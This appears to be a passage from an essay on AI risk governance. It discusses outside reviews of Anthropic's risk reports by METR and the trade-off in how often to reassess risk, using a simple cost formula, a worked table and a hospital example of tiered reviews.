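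Outsiders can check little of this. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and point out where a removal mattered. That is much better than having only the company's word, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

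The value of an outside review depends on the reviewers' access. METR worked on the November study from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but removed nothing. Still, reviewers who see only the company's own argument are unlikely to discover something the company overlooked.

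METR had criticised the previous report as well. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. When METR (2026) published its findings in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. An outside review can therefore trigger a new assessment on its own, though slowly. The November review appeared 16 weeks after the August report's coverage date.

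Estimates of the speed-up in AI progress can change considerably in 16 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September, and that later estimates were about 1.7 and then 1.9. Part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the calculation. If the pace of progress really has doubled, a six-month review now covers as much change as a yearly review used to.

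### The cost of reassessing too often

One response is to assess more often, which Anthropic has already tried. Its first policy required comprehensive tests every three months. In 2024, it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to improve the tests, and it then extended the interval to six months. It said that teams had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of more thorough ones, and that it wanted to avoid rushed attempts to find out what its models could do. This explanation is plausible, although a company has an interest in testing less often.

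A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let C be the cost of a review, T the number of years between reviews, F the number of new faults per year, and H the harm that a fault causes per year until someone finds it. If every review finds every fault, a fault lasts for half an interval on average, so:

**yearly cost = C ÷ T + F × H × T ÷ 2**

Suppose a review costs £20,000, a serious fault appears once every two years, and it does £320,000 of harm a year. The costs are then:

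| Time between reviews | Reviews | Harm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £80,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| 6 months | £40,000 | £40,000 | £80,000 |
| 12 months | £20,000 | £80,000 | £100,000 |

Six months is the best interval here. In general, the best interval is √(2C ÷ FH), so a review that costs a quarter as much should happen twice as often. A hospital may reasonably refuse to put a price on a patient's death, but it can still use the calculation to see how long a fault would last.

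If the hospital's quarterly reviews were so rushed that each had only a 50% chance of finding a fault, the average fault would last four and a half months, compared with three months under thorough reviews twice a year. Even if each rushed review cost half as much, the total would be £100,000 a year. Faults could last even longer in practice, because a reviewer who copies last quarter's answers will miss the same fault every time.

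The main danger of routine reassessment is that reviewers will copy their previous answers. They can easily answer "No" to a question like "Has the risk changed?" without checking, especially when they have several forms to complete. The hospital could require every review to include at least one new measurement, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians caught that month. It could also ask the reviewer to identify and check the assumption most likely to have failed since the last review.

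The solution that takes the least work is to use different levels of review. Microsoft screens its models and assesses only some in depth, and the EU code allows lighter tests between full assessments. At the hospital, every model update could trigger an automatic test on old letters, which might take an hour. Access to new data or a new ability, such as sending letters, would trigger an assessment of that change and everything it affects. A full assessment would follow once a year, after any serious error, or whenever the total change since the last one passed the limit. The pharmacist's monthly check of real drafts would continue throughout, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something has changed.
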